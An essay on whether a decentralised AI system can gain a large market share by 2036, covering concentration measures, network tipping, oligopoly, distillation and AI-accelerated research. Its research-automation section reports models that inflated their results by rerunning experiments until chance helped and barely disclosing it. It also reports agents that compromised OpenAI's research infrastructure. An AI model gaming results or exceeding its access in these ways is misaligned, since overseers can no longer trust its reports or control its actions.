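# Whether a widely used AI system can stay influential and decentralised over the next ten years

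## What counts as an influential and decentralised AI system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is decentralised when no single party can change it, withhold it or shut it down for most of the people who use it. It is influential when so many people and firms use it that its design and rules shape what they do. Many systems have only one of these properties. The most popular chatbots are influential, but each belongs to a company that could change it or shut it down at any time. Many hobby projects are decentralised but have very few users. It is unclear whether a system can have both properties and keep them until the end of 2036 while competing with other systems.

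The answer affects who controls AI in the long run, because control over something others need tends to grow. Nottingham describes how this happens in communication networks in *RFC 9518* (2023), an essay published in the same series as the internet's technical standards. A party that other people's traffic must pass through can watch what they do and shape or block that traffic, and a state with authority over that party can use the same powers. A central provider can also improve its service with data its rivals lack. The operator of an AI system that writes a firm's software and answers its customers would probably be in a stronger position still, because the system does the firm's work rather than just carrying messages about it. Nottingham grants that centralisation has benefits, because large providers can be cheaper and the public can monitor one institution more easily than a thousand.

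Estimates of how far the economy already relies on AI depend on how firms are counted. A quarter of American employer businesses (25.0%) used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to the Census Bureau results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. That figure counts every business equally, whatever its size. In a Federal Reserve (2026) comparison of surveys from late 2025, the share was 18% by the Census count and 78% in another survey that weights each firm by its number of employees. Differences in respondents and questions presumably explain some of the gap, but most large employers had evidently adopted AI in some form. The models come from few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI are the leading developers in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are among the leaders in China.

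### Four kinds of system

A company's own service, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on machines that the company owns or rents. The company keeps the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output, so nobody else can run the model without the company's consent.

The developer of an open-weight model family publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. A firm can run the model on its own computers or pay one of the many companies, called hosts, that run it for customers. Publishing the weights is not enough to make a model open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires detailed information about the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. Models with disclosed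 and available training data made up 79.3% of downloads in the years to 2022 and about 39% in 2025. This matters for control because a host with only the weights can run and adjust a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

A shared protocol is a public set of rules by which programs exchange messages. Email runs on protocols, and in AI the Model Context Protocol lets models use outside tools and data. The programs at each end can have different owners. The people who write a protocol's next version and those who run its largest installations have power over it.

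A token-run network, such as Bittensor, pays people in digital tokens for contributing models or computing power. It keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Participants commit tokens as a stake, which gives them voting weight and a share of the rewards.

Each system's network consists of its developers, hosts, users and connected software. Products often combine these kinds of system. For example, a company's closed model may connect to its customers' databases through an open protocol, and a token-run network may serve an open-weight model that somebody else trained.

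### Control at different layers

Every AI service depends on several layers: chips, data centres, training, model weights, hosting, protocols and applications. Control can be spread widely at one layer and concentrated at another. For example, a hundred hosts may offer the same open-weight model and compete hard on price, but all rent machines from the few companies that hold most of the world's AI computing power. One developer may also decide whether the model will have a successor.

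Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 open-weight models with more than trivial use. Many different developers made them, but nearly all the models reach the public through one website. The study also found intermediaries that compress or repackage other developers' models to run on ordinary machines. Such groups hardly existed a few years earlier, yet three of them accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Whether they hold any power depends on how one credits those downloads. Counting by uploader makes the repackager LM Studio Community the largest "developer" of the year to August 2025, with 16.4% of downloads. Tracing each file to its underlying model would credit that share to the original developers. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use the second for some of their analyses.

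Blockchain researchers have had this problem for longer and have a more careful procedure for it. Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022), in *SoK*, divide a blockchain into eight layers, from hardware up to governance and geography. For each layer, they identify a resource, the parties that control it, and the system properties at risk if one party holds too much. In Bitcoin's consensus layer, the resource is computing power and the parties are the miners who supply it. A miner with a majority of this power could rewrite recent transactions or stop new ones.

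The procedure applies to AI with little change. At the hosting layer, the resource is capacity for inference (running a trained model to produce output), and the property at risk is users' ability to get an answer at all. At the weights layer, the resource is the ability to issue a new version, and the risk is that the model stops behaving as its users expect.

Ovezik and colleagues derive the Minimum Decentralization Test from this scheme. A system fails if, at any layer, one legal person controls enough of the resource to violate a property that matters. They judge systems as they are at a given moment, whatever the design would allow in theory, so a network gets no credit for letting anyone join if one firm in fact supplies it.

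The "any layer" rule is strict because, as Nottingham observes, efforts to decentralise a function often just move the central point elsewhere, such as into governance or deployment. His example is email, which became more centralised without any change to the protocol being needed. The protocol lets anyone run a mail server, so no central server exists. But the fight against spam has made running a mail server laborious, and most people now leave the job to a specialist. The biggest operators also apply their own filters, and when one of them decides that a small server's mail is unwanted, the small server's operator has little recourse.

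### Three senses of decentralisation

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether a system is decentralised, because the word has several meanings. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished three of them in his 2017 essay "The Meaning of Decentralization", which the Foundation for Economic Education republished as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*.

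Architectural decentralisation concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many of them can break down at once before it fails. Political decentralisation concerns how many individuals or organisations ultimately control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns whether the system behaves like a single object or a swarm. Buterin's rule of thumb for logical decentralisation is to imagine cutting the system in half, users and providers together, and ask whether both halves would keep working as independent units. The English language would keep working, but a traditional corporation, which is also centralised in the other two senses, would not. Buterin considers blockchains architecturally and politically decentralised but logically centralised, because everybody has to agree on one ledger.

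An AI system can be decentralised in one of the three senses but not in another. A company's chatbot may run in dozens of data centres on several continents, which makes it architecturally dispersed, but it still has one owner. An open-weight model passes the cutting test because each copy runs independently. A token-run network fails it because, after the cut, the two halves would soon disagree about who owns which tokens.

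a16z's *The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, a reply to Buterin from a venture capital firm, argues that only the political sense is worth keeping. Computer scientists already have words such as "redundant" and "fault tolerant" for the architectural sense, and what people worry about when they call a network too centralised is power. For the question of who controls AI this seems right, and the test for 2036 below is a test of political decentralisation. The other two senses still matter as causes. Buterin notes that architectural centralisation often leads to political centralisation, though not always. An online community may gather on one company's forum for convenience, and the owner gains little power from this if everyone would leave as soon as the owner misbehaved. Logical centralisation makes political decentralisation harder too, since people who must share one state of affairs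 cannot settle a quarrel by going separate ways.

He also warns that counting machines or firms can be misleading, because they can share a point of failure. Four jet engines are safer than one, but they offer less of an advantage if the same factory employee sabotaged all four. Similarly, ten hosts that run the same model share its faults.

### Measuring concentration

Three measures turn up repeatedly in work on this subject. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). One squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the squares:

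HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares, which gives larger firms disproportionate weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which yield 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many small firms divide a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. American authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above that. Some researchers express shares as fractions, so that the index runs from 0 to 1.

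The Gini coefficient, often used to study income, measures inequality across the whole group. It is based on a plot of the cumulative share held by the parties, ordered from smallest to largest. The plot is a straight diagonal if all parties hold equal shares, and it curves further below the diagonal as the shares become more unequal. The coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one party out of many holds everything.

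Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), proposed a third measure because the Gini coefficient does not measure how many parties an attacker would have to win over. Their Nakamoto coefficient, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, is the smallest number of parties that together hold a majority. They imagine a currency with 1,000 exchanges, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.8, and ten miners, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.7. Compromising the system might take only three miners but 57 exchanges, even though the higher Gini coefficient means that the exchanges' shares are less equal.

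Suppose one firm publishes an open-weight model and ten hosts each serve a tenth of its traffic. Hosting has an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, as does the market of ten equal widget makers in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). Publishing has an HHI of 100² = 10,000.

| Layer | HHI | Gini coefficient | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting (ten hosts with 10% each) | 1,000 | 0 | 6 |
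| Publishing (one firm) | 10,000 | 0.9, if nine other firms could have published but did not | 1 |

With ten equal hosts, six are needed for a majority, because five have exactly half. The Gini coefficient for publishing is 0.9 only if the count includes nine firms that publish nothing. If it includes only the actual publisher, the coefficient is 0. It is also 0 for hosting, whether there are two equal hosts or ten. Srinivasan and Lee had the same problem deciding whom to count when they measured Bitcoin ownership. Including everyone on earth pushed the coefficient above 0.99, so they had to choose an arbitrary cut-off for who counted as an owner. The HHI and the Nakamoto coefficient are more useful than the Gini coefficient for questions of control.

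Averaging the two layers would give an HHI of 5,500, which describes neither layer. Srinivasan and Lee instead take the lowest Nakamoto coefficient among the essential parts of a system, because an attacker needs only one way in. For the imaginary model, that is 1. They also got 1 for both Bitcoin and Ethereum in July 2017, because most participants in each network ran a single piece of software. They acknowledge that the result depends heavily on which parts are considered essential. Excluding shared software would make the result the lowest coefficient among the remaining parts, while including Ethereum's founder would give Ethereum a 1 regardless of its software.

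### The test for the end of 2036

A system passes the test if it meets two conditions on December 31, 2036:

- **Influence.** It carries at least a fifth of the use in a named market, such as software development in the United States or customer service in the European Union.
- **Decentralisation.** No party can change it, withhold it or close it for most of its users.

The thresholds are illustrative. There is no economic reason to choose a fifth in particular, and a tenth or a third would also be defensible. A fifth is large enough that other firms would have to take account of the system, but it still leaves room for rivals, since up to five systems could reach it in the same market.

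That arithmetic holds only for shares of use. It fails for shares of customers because, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, one business can pay several AI providers, so the providers' adoption rates do not add up to the overall rate. Shares of spending can mislead because a few businesses may account for most of it. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses payments by customers of the finance platform Ramp, reports that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. A system could therefore reach a fifth of spending through a few technology firms even if most of the economy did not use it. The test has to specify a unit as well as a market, and the number of tasks done is probably the fairest unit where figures exist.

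The second condition is looser than the Minimum Decentralization Test in one respect, because a system can pass even if one party could inconvenience a few users or briefly interrupt the service. It is also narrower than Nottingham's definition of centralisation, which covers small groups as well as single entities and includes the power to observe users or extract rent from them. A system might therefore pass even if three firms acting together could shut it down, or if one firm collected large fees from its users. "Party" includes governments. Buterin describes a blockchain with 70% of its miners in one country, whose government decides to seize their equipment. An AI system with most of its hosts in one jurisdiction would be exposed to the same risk.

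A company's own service fails the second condition almost by definition, however many data centres it has. Protocols and token-run networks can pass or fail, depending on who writes the rules and who holds the stake. The imaginary model with ten hosts is harder to judge. No host could close it for more than a tenth of its users. Its publisher cannot alter or delete the copies on the hosts' machines, so in that sense the system is safe from the publisher too, despite the HHI of 10,000. But the publisher can keep the next version to itself. Models become outdated within months, so hosts left with the old one might lose their customers to a rival within a year, and the publisher would then have closed the system by withholding the new version. The model passes only if another developer could release an acceptable successor before that happened.

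## The view that one system will dominate

People who hold this view expect AI to develop like web search, where one company has had most of the market for two decades. Their economic argument is that the biggest developer has lower costs per customer and better data, so it pulls ahead over several years. Their argument from research automation is that AI now helps to build better AI, so the first developer to automate its research could get far ahead of the others within a year or two. If either argument is right, a decentralised system could pass the test for 2036 only by becoming the dominant system, with no serious rivals.

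Korinek and Vipra set out the economic argument at length in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They found fierce competition in November 2024 and asked what could end it, but they did not predict a monopoly.

### Training costs and the number of survivors

A developer spends a large sum on training a model before any customer pays. Adapting the model to each kind of work costs less, and each answer costs relatively little. If the number of customers doubles, the training cost per customer halves. One model can also write code, edit documents and plan holidays, so the developer of a general model spreads the training cost over many industries, while a specialist has to recover it from one.

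This advantage grows as training gets more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and that spending on computing power for the most capable models had roughly tripled each year. The number of developers a market can support is roughly the money left after running costs, divided by what one developer must spend to stay at the frontier (the most capable models of the day). If customers pay $300 billion a year above running costs and staying at the frontier costs $50 billion, the market has room for six developers. If that cost then triples each year while the money available only doubles, there is room for four developers after one year, two after two and one after three. If both grow at the same rate, there is room for six indefinitely. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will grow faster.

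Price competition could speed up this process. In Korinek and Vipra's comparison of the leading models, users preferred OpenAI's best to Google's about 55% of the time, close to an even split. Customers who see so little difference buy the cheaper product, and prices fall towards running costs. That leaves nothing to pay for training, so developers depend on investors who hope to own the survivor. Digital platforms went through years of such losses in the early 2000s before a shake-out left one or a few in each market. Korinek and Vipra see early signs of a shake-out in AI too. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing deal.

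Costs alone might reduce the number of developers, but the decline could stop at three or four firms. Costs favour a single survivor only if the market stays small relative to the cost of training.

### Data from users

Each conversation with an AI system gives its developer some information about what users want and where the model fails. The developer can use this to improve the model, which attracts more users and produces more data. Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller modelled this loop in *Competing with Big Data* (2021). In their model, two firms repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation, and the firm with more user data can produce quality more cheaply. Under very mild conditions, the market moves towards monopoly. Both firms then have little reason to innovate, because the smaller one cannot catch up at a reasonable cost and the larger one faces little threat. The dominant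 firm may also be able to enter and dominate a neighbouring market where the same data is useful.

Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright reached a more conditional result in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In their model, the advantage depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines. If a developer learns most of what it can from its first million conversations, a rival with a tenth of the leader's users may have a product nearly as good. Korinek and Vipra report a similar finding by the economist Joshua Gans and add that user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. The loop is therefore a weaker argument for dominance in AI than in search engines, at least for data that a developer pools across its users.

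Hagiu and Wright also consider what a product learns about an individual customer. An assistant that has worked on a firm's software for two years has information about the firm that an equally capable newcomer lacks. This raises the firm's switching cost, which is what it must spend or give up to move to a rival. But it helps every established developer, including the smaller ones, keep its existing customers, so it would tend to keep market shares stable rather than give everything to the leader.

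### Control of neighbouring layers

A developer can gain further advantages by owning the chips its model runs on and the products that use it. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its Gemini models on them and puts the models into Gmail and its office software. It avoids paying a chip supplier's profit margin and can reach its existing customers without a separate sale. A developer with only a model has to rent machines, often from a competitor, and persuade people to buy another product.

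Korinek and Vipra worry that a supplier with its own model could use this dependence against other developers. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. They are also concerned about access to training data. They cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, so newcomers can no longer freely gather everything that the first developers did. Developers can partly replace this material with artificial data made by their own models, but that takes more computing power.

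Owning several layers of the AI industry can lower prices and improve quality. It also gives an advantage to several companies at once. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all own data centres and sell software to businesses, and each can keep its own models in use even if another company's are somewhat better.

### How a market tips

Costs and data matter more if adoption leads to further adoption. Economists say a product has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable or cheaper to supply as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) showed how this can lead one product to dominate a market.

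In a simple version of his model, users arrive one at a time and choose between systems A and B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and the order of arrival is random. A user who prefers B values it more than A by an amount d. Every existing adopter of a system adds s to its value, because more adopters bring more connected software, for example. That user therefore chooses A when the benefit of A's extra adopters outweighs the preference for B:

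s × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > d

Dividing both sides by s shows that A needs a lead of d/s. If d is 10 and s is 0.1, that is 100 adopters. Once A's lead passes 100, even people who prefer B choose A. Each of them adds to the lead, so nobody chooses B again. Economists call this tipping. The same happens in B's favour if B's lead passes 100.

The lead behaves like a running count of heads minus tails in repeated coin tosses, which will eventually pass 100 in one direction or the other. If tastes are evenly divided, this takes about 10,000 adopters on average, and the winner is decided by chance, so it can be the system that would have served people worse in the long run. If 52 of every 100 arrivals prefer A, it takes about 2,500 adopters, and A almost always wins.

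How well this describes AI depends mainly on s. Korinek and Vipra judge that s is small, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins. If s is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the required lead rises to 1,000 adopters. The average wait grows with the square of the lead, to about a million adopters, and several generations of models might be replaced in that time. The benefit may also level off. If adopters after the fiftieth add nothing and s is 0.1, the network benefit never exceeds 5, so a user who values B by 10 more than A always chooses B. Many AI customers also change systems or use more than one, which users in Arthur's model cannot do.

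Interoperability weakens tipping further. Suppose that software written for A works equally well with B. Each user then benefits from everyone who has adopted either system:

- **Value of A:** v + s × (adopters of A + adopters of B)
- **Value of B:** v + d + s × (adopters of A + adopters of B)

Here v is what A would be worth with no other users. If the two systems are fully compatible, the terms for adopters are identical and cancel out. Someone who prefers B then values it d more than A whatever its market share, so they always choose B, and both systems survive. If compatibility is partial, so that each adopter of the rival system adds only 90% as much value as an adopter of one's own, the lead A needs to win that person over is d/(0.1 × s), or 1,000 adopters instead of 100.

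The leading firm may prevent compatibility between rival systems. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society, while smaller firms tend to favour it. In their model, people also want to join the network they expect to be large, so a famous company can win customers because everyone expects it to win. In AI, the Model Context Protocol already makes rival models partly compatible, but it does not transfer what an assistant has learned about its customer.

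A market can tip towards a product that nobody owns. System A could be an open protocol or a family of open-weight models, and the same arithmetic would then make it hard for a company's service to displace it. However, the economics of training favour owners, because each new model costs money and whoever pays wants to recover it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe a kind of increasing returns that earlier digital platforms did not have. A developer whose internal models are better than its competitors' can use them to build its next model faster, and that model then speeds up work on the one after it. The leader's advantage grows as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. This process needs no network effects and hardly any customers, so interoperability would not stop it.

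Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its closest rival and works 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, it makes 18 months of progress at the rival's pace, so its lead grows from three months to nine. If nothing else changes, the lead reaches 15 months a year later. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that the prospect of a decisive advantage gives companies a strong incentive to take humans out of the process.

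The 1.5 in this example is the leader's speed relative to its rival's. If both use equally good AI agents, both may work much faster without changing the lead. The speed-up also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If agents triple the speed of half the work and leave the other half unchanged, the whole job takes two-thirds as long, which makes the developer 1.5 times as fast. Even if agents did their half instantly, the developer would be only twice as fast.

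OpenAI has published some of the most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work in the company's research organisation. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although available computing power had also grown.

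OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

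The median OpenAI researcher also said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without them, a gain of about two-thirds in the value of labour. But the question was hypothetical. OpenAI's rivals also have agents, so its gain relative to them is probably much smaller.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could come up with a new idea as well as carry out tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a technique that lets a model learn from its own mistakes. On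 a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The researchers reduced this figure to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training and excluding improvements outside the rules. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. A human therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time that such agents save. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their result is early and comes from a single research problem.

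*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes case studies in which agents had similar difficulties. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. By contrast, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

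The two bodies of evidence are compatible because agents already do a lot of the engineering in AI research, while humans still supply most of the judgment about what to try and whether it worked. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced, and people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. A lead that grows by half a month every month therefore seems possible, but none of these results shows that any developer has one.

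Safety problems could slow the leader down as well. In July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The leader is likely to meet such problems before its rivals.

### The singleton hypothesis

The broadest version of the view concerns political power as well as markets. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

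In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that whether a single AI project could come to dominate depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes days or weeks, one project will probably complete it before any other begins, and could then use its system to stop the others. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it together and none is likely to gain such an advantage. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible, because the gaps between competitors in past technology races were often about that long.

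A singleton is much harder to achieve than market dominance. A company with 90% of all AI use would still have to obey governments that could tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. The hypothesis also has no date, so Bostrom could be right about the distant future even if several systems compete in 2036. The hypothesis matters for the next ten years only if automated research produces a very large lead within that time.

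### Whether know-how spreads faster than leads grow

The main objection to the idea of a runaway lead is that followers do not have to discover everything themselves. They can hire the leader's staff, read its papers, study its products and learn from its success that a goal is achievable. Spies helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States.

In the earlier example, the leader gains half a month on its rival every month. If the rival also copies a tenth of the gap each month, the lead stops growing when it reaches five months, because the rival then recovers half a month every month. But a longer lead might also bring better research tools, which would increase the leader's speed advantage. If the leader works 1.5 times as fast as its rival with a three-month lead and twice as fast with a six-month lead, the lead keeps growing unless the rival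 copies at least a sixth of the gap each month. The table shows the lead after one year, starting from three months.

| Share of the gap copied each month | Speed advantage fixed at 1.5 | Speed advantage grows with the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 22 months |
| A tenth | 4.4 months | 6.7 months |
| A quarter | 2.0 months | 1.1 months |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why people who agree about research automation can still disagree about its result. People will predict one winner if they expect slow copying and growing advantages, or a close race if they expect fast copying.

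The record up to late 2024 suggests that competitors can copy a leading system quickly. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead and most of the market. By November 2024, sixteen developers had better models than the original GPT-4. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had also improved its models, but users preferred its best one to the fourth-ranked developer's in only 58% of comparisons. Open-weight models have also stayed within months of the most advanced models. Research was not heavily automated during this period, so this record is weaker evidence about the next ten years than about the last few.

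Automation could speed up copying or slow it down. Human researchers take what they know to their next employer, but agents do not, and fewer people may understand a discovery that agents made. Developers also publish less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT. But agents can help a follower reproduce what others have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. AI systems still struggle with harder copying tasks. In Epoch AI's experiment, even models that had memorised the human method, or were given the paper, could not match the method's results.

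The leader can slow copying by keeping its best model private, so that rivals cannot study the model's answers or train on them. But customers cannot use the model either, so the leader has to compete for them with an older one. Its lead does not increase its market share until it releases the better model or something built with it.

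## The view that a few rival systems will share the market

A few companies could also share the market for a long time, an arrangement economists call an oligopoly. Boeing and Airbus, for example, have sold nearly all large passenger jets since the late 1990s. People who expect the same of AI accept that training costs limit the number of developers, but think several will survive. There would still be competition in 2036, but mostly between companies' own services, which fail the second condition of the test because their owners can change or withdraw them. A decentralised system would have to win its fifth of a market against several well-funded rivals.

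The Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, has moved towards this view. In March 2024, its researchers described the market for large AI models as "winner-takes-most", with OpenAI's GPT-4 at the top of the rankings. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, report that this dominance had eroded by November 2025 and that competition among models had surprised them.

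### Different strengths

Rivals can coexist if each is better at something. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to win as many head-to-head comparisons as they can. In one example, two developers with opposite strengths compete on two equally important skills, and each is four times as productive in its strong skill as in its weak one. In equilibrium, each invests only in its strong skill, winning two-thirds of the comparisons there and losing two-thirds in the other. Neither gains by switching, because the first dollar spent on its weak skill would raise its win rate only half as much as the last dollar spent on its strong one. With the same costs, both would keep specialising as long as each was at least twice as productive in its strong skill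 as in its weak one.

Raman and colleagues also analysed ratings from LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, from March 2024 to September 2026. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was either above average in every quarter or below average in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall level would suggest. Most other differences were temporary, and specialisation has declined after an early rise. Developers also improved most where they were weakest. A developer that was 10 points further behind the leader in a category tended to improve by 4.8 points more in that category at its next release.

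Customers' choices are better evidence that the differences matter. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. No model led in every use. Programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models.

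In Arthur's model of tipping, strong preferences like these increase the lead that one system needs before everybody chooses it. But they could also produce a different winner for each kind of work. If one company sold 80% of the AI used in software development and another sold 80% of the AI used in customer service, the economy would have two large AI companies, but buyers in either market would have little choice.

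### How know-how spreads

Researchers who left older developers founded some of today's leading ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral, the leading French developer, in 2023. California, where most of the leading American developers are, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Published research also helps new developers. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

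A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Developers do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a company can also put millions of questions to a competitor's model and train on the answers, often in breach of the competitor's terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

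American security agencies made a broader accusation in September. According to a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and has saved them considerable time and money. Neither accuser is neutral, and the agencies' dates are not all consistent. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. Still, distillation on even a fraction of the alleged scale would help explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones. It is less likely to put a follower ahead, because a follower cannot copy a model until the leader releases it.

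How long a leader can keep its advantage also depends on what makes its models good. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test came from computing power, methods shared across the field, and the developer's own methods. Computing power accounted for 77% of the best model's score in the earliest period and 88% in the latest. Developers' own methods mattered much more for smaller models. If this is right, any company that can pay for enough chips can stay close to the leader, but few companies without that money can.

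In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, instead attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have usually been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, Mertens and colleagues probably overestimated how much computing power contributed. Their data also end in March 2025, before any of today's leading models came out.

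Anthropic treats its methods as valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan says, secrecy could protect a leader for longer, but a rival with less money could catch up through a good idea.

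Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. But models with similar scores can differ greatly in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that strong and weak models eventually converge on any measure with a ceiling, because the leader has less and less room to improve. If one model gets 98% of steps right and another gets 96%, the first will complete a 50-step task without error 36% of the time and the second 13%.

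### Second suppliers

Large buyers often keep a second supplier so that the first cannot exploit them. In the early 1980s, IBM insisted on another source for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and Intel licensed the design to AMD. Küsters and Kullas describe similar moves in AI. Microsoft has added Anthropic's Claude models to its business products alongside OpenAI's, and OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft by signing a large cloud contract with Oracle.

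Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on AI and moves a tenth of its work to a second supplier, at an extra engineering cost of $200,000. The move pays for itself if the main supplier responds by cutting its price by just over 2% on the remaining $9 million. The second supplier also protects the firm against a breakdown or a sudden change of terms. A firm that spends $10,000 a year would not bother, but the choices of large customers matter most because a small number of them bring in most of the leading developers' business revenue.

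*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes software that makes using several models cheaper by sending each request to any one of them. It also points out that many firms still depend on one provider because they have built tools around its model. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms that use several models give nearly all their work to one of them.

A second supplier may not be able to stay at the frontier with only a small share of the work. In the earlier example of a $300 billion market where staying at the frontier costs $50 billion, a supplier with a tenth of the market has $30 billion to spend, so it falls behind unless it gets money from elsewhere. Buyers who want a real alternative in 2036 may have to give the second supplier more of their work than they would need to give it just to get a discount.

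### From coexistence to fragmentation

Several systems can survive and still leave their users with little choice. If their tools, data formats and permissions are incompatible, a firm cannot easily combine the systems or move its work from one to another. In such a fragmented market, suppliers compete for new customers, but their existing customers are unlikely to leave.

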